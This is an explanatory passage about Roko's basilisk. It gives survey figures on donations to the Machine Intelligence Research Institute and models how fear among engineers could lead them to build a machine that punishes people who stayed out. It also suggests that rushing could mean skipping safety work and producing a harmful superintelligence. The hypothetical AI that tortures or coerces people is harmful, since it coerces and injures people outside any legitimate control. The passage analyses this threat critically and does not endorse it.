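The survey also covered donations to Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have given money, and so were people who had only worried about it. Anyone who takes the dangers of AI seriously is more likely both to worry about the basilisk and to donate, so these figures don't show that the basilisk caused the donations. The believers gave $6,601 in total, roughly what one would expect from 5% of the respondents.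 Among people who had worried, the most common donation was ten dollars, far less than the entire disposable income the basilisk was supposed to demand.

Belief could in principle make the threat come true. Suppose again that any ten of twenty engineers could build Bob, and that each has heard that the others are planning a machine that will punish everyone who stayed out. An engineer loses 10 by joining, or 100 if she stays out and the others finish the machine, so she should join if she thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that they will finish it. If all twenty think so, they all join and the machine gets built, although they would all have preferred that nobody had started. In a bank run, a sound bank fails in the same way, because depositors who fear that others will withdraw their money rush to withdraw their own.

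This version avoids most of the difficulties with Roko's argument. The engineers respond to one another, so nobody has to predict a mind that doesn't exist yet, and Bob will punish people because the engineers designed him to.

But the engineers, unlike the depositors, have a way out. Once they join, they write the program and can leave the punishment out. Each of them would be at least as safe with a harmless machine. They would keep the punishment only if they had come to want it, or if each feared that the others would treat any change as disloyalty. Yudkowsky responded to the suggestion that his own design might torture people by saying that he "would just build a different AI instead".

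Fear of the threat could do damage even if nobody programmed a machine to punish. Engineers who thought they had to hurry might skip safety work, which could produce a superintelligence that harmed everyone, including the people who helped build it.
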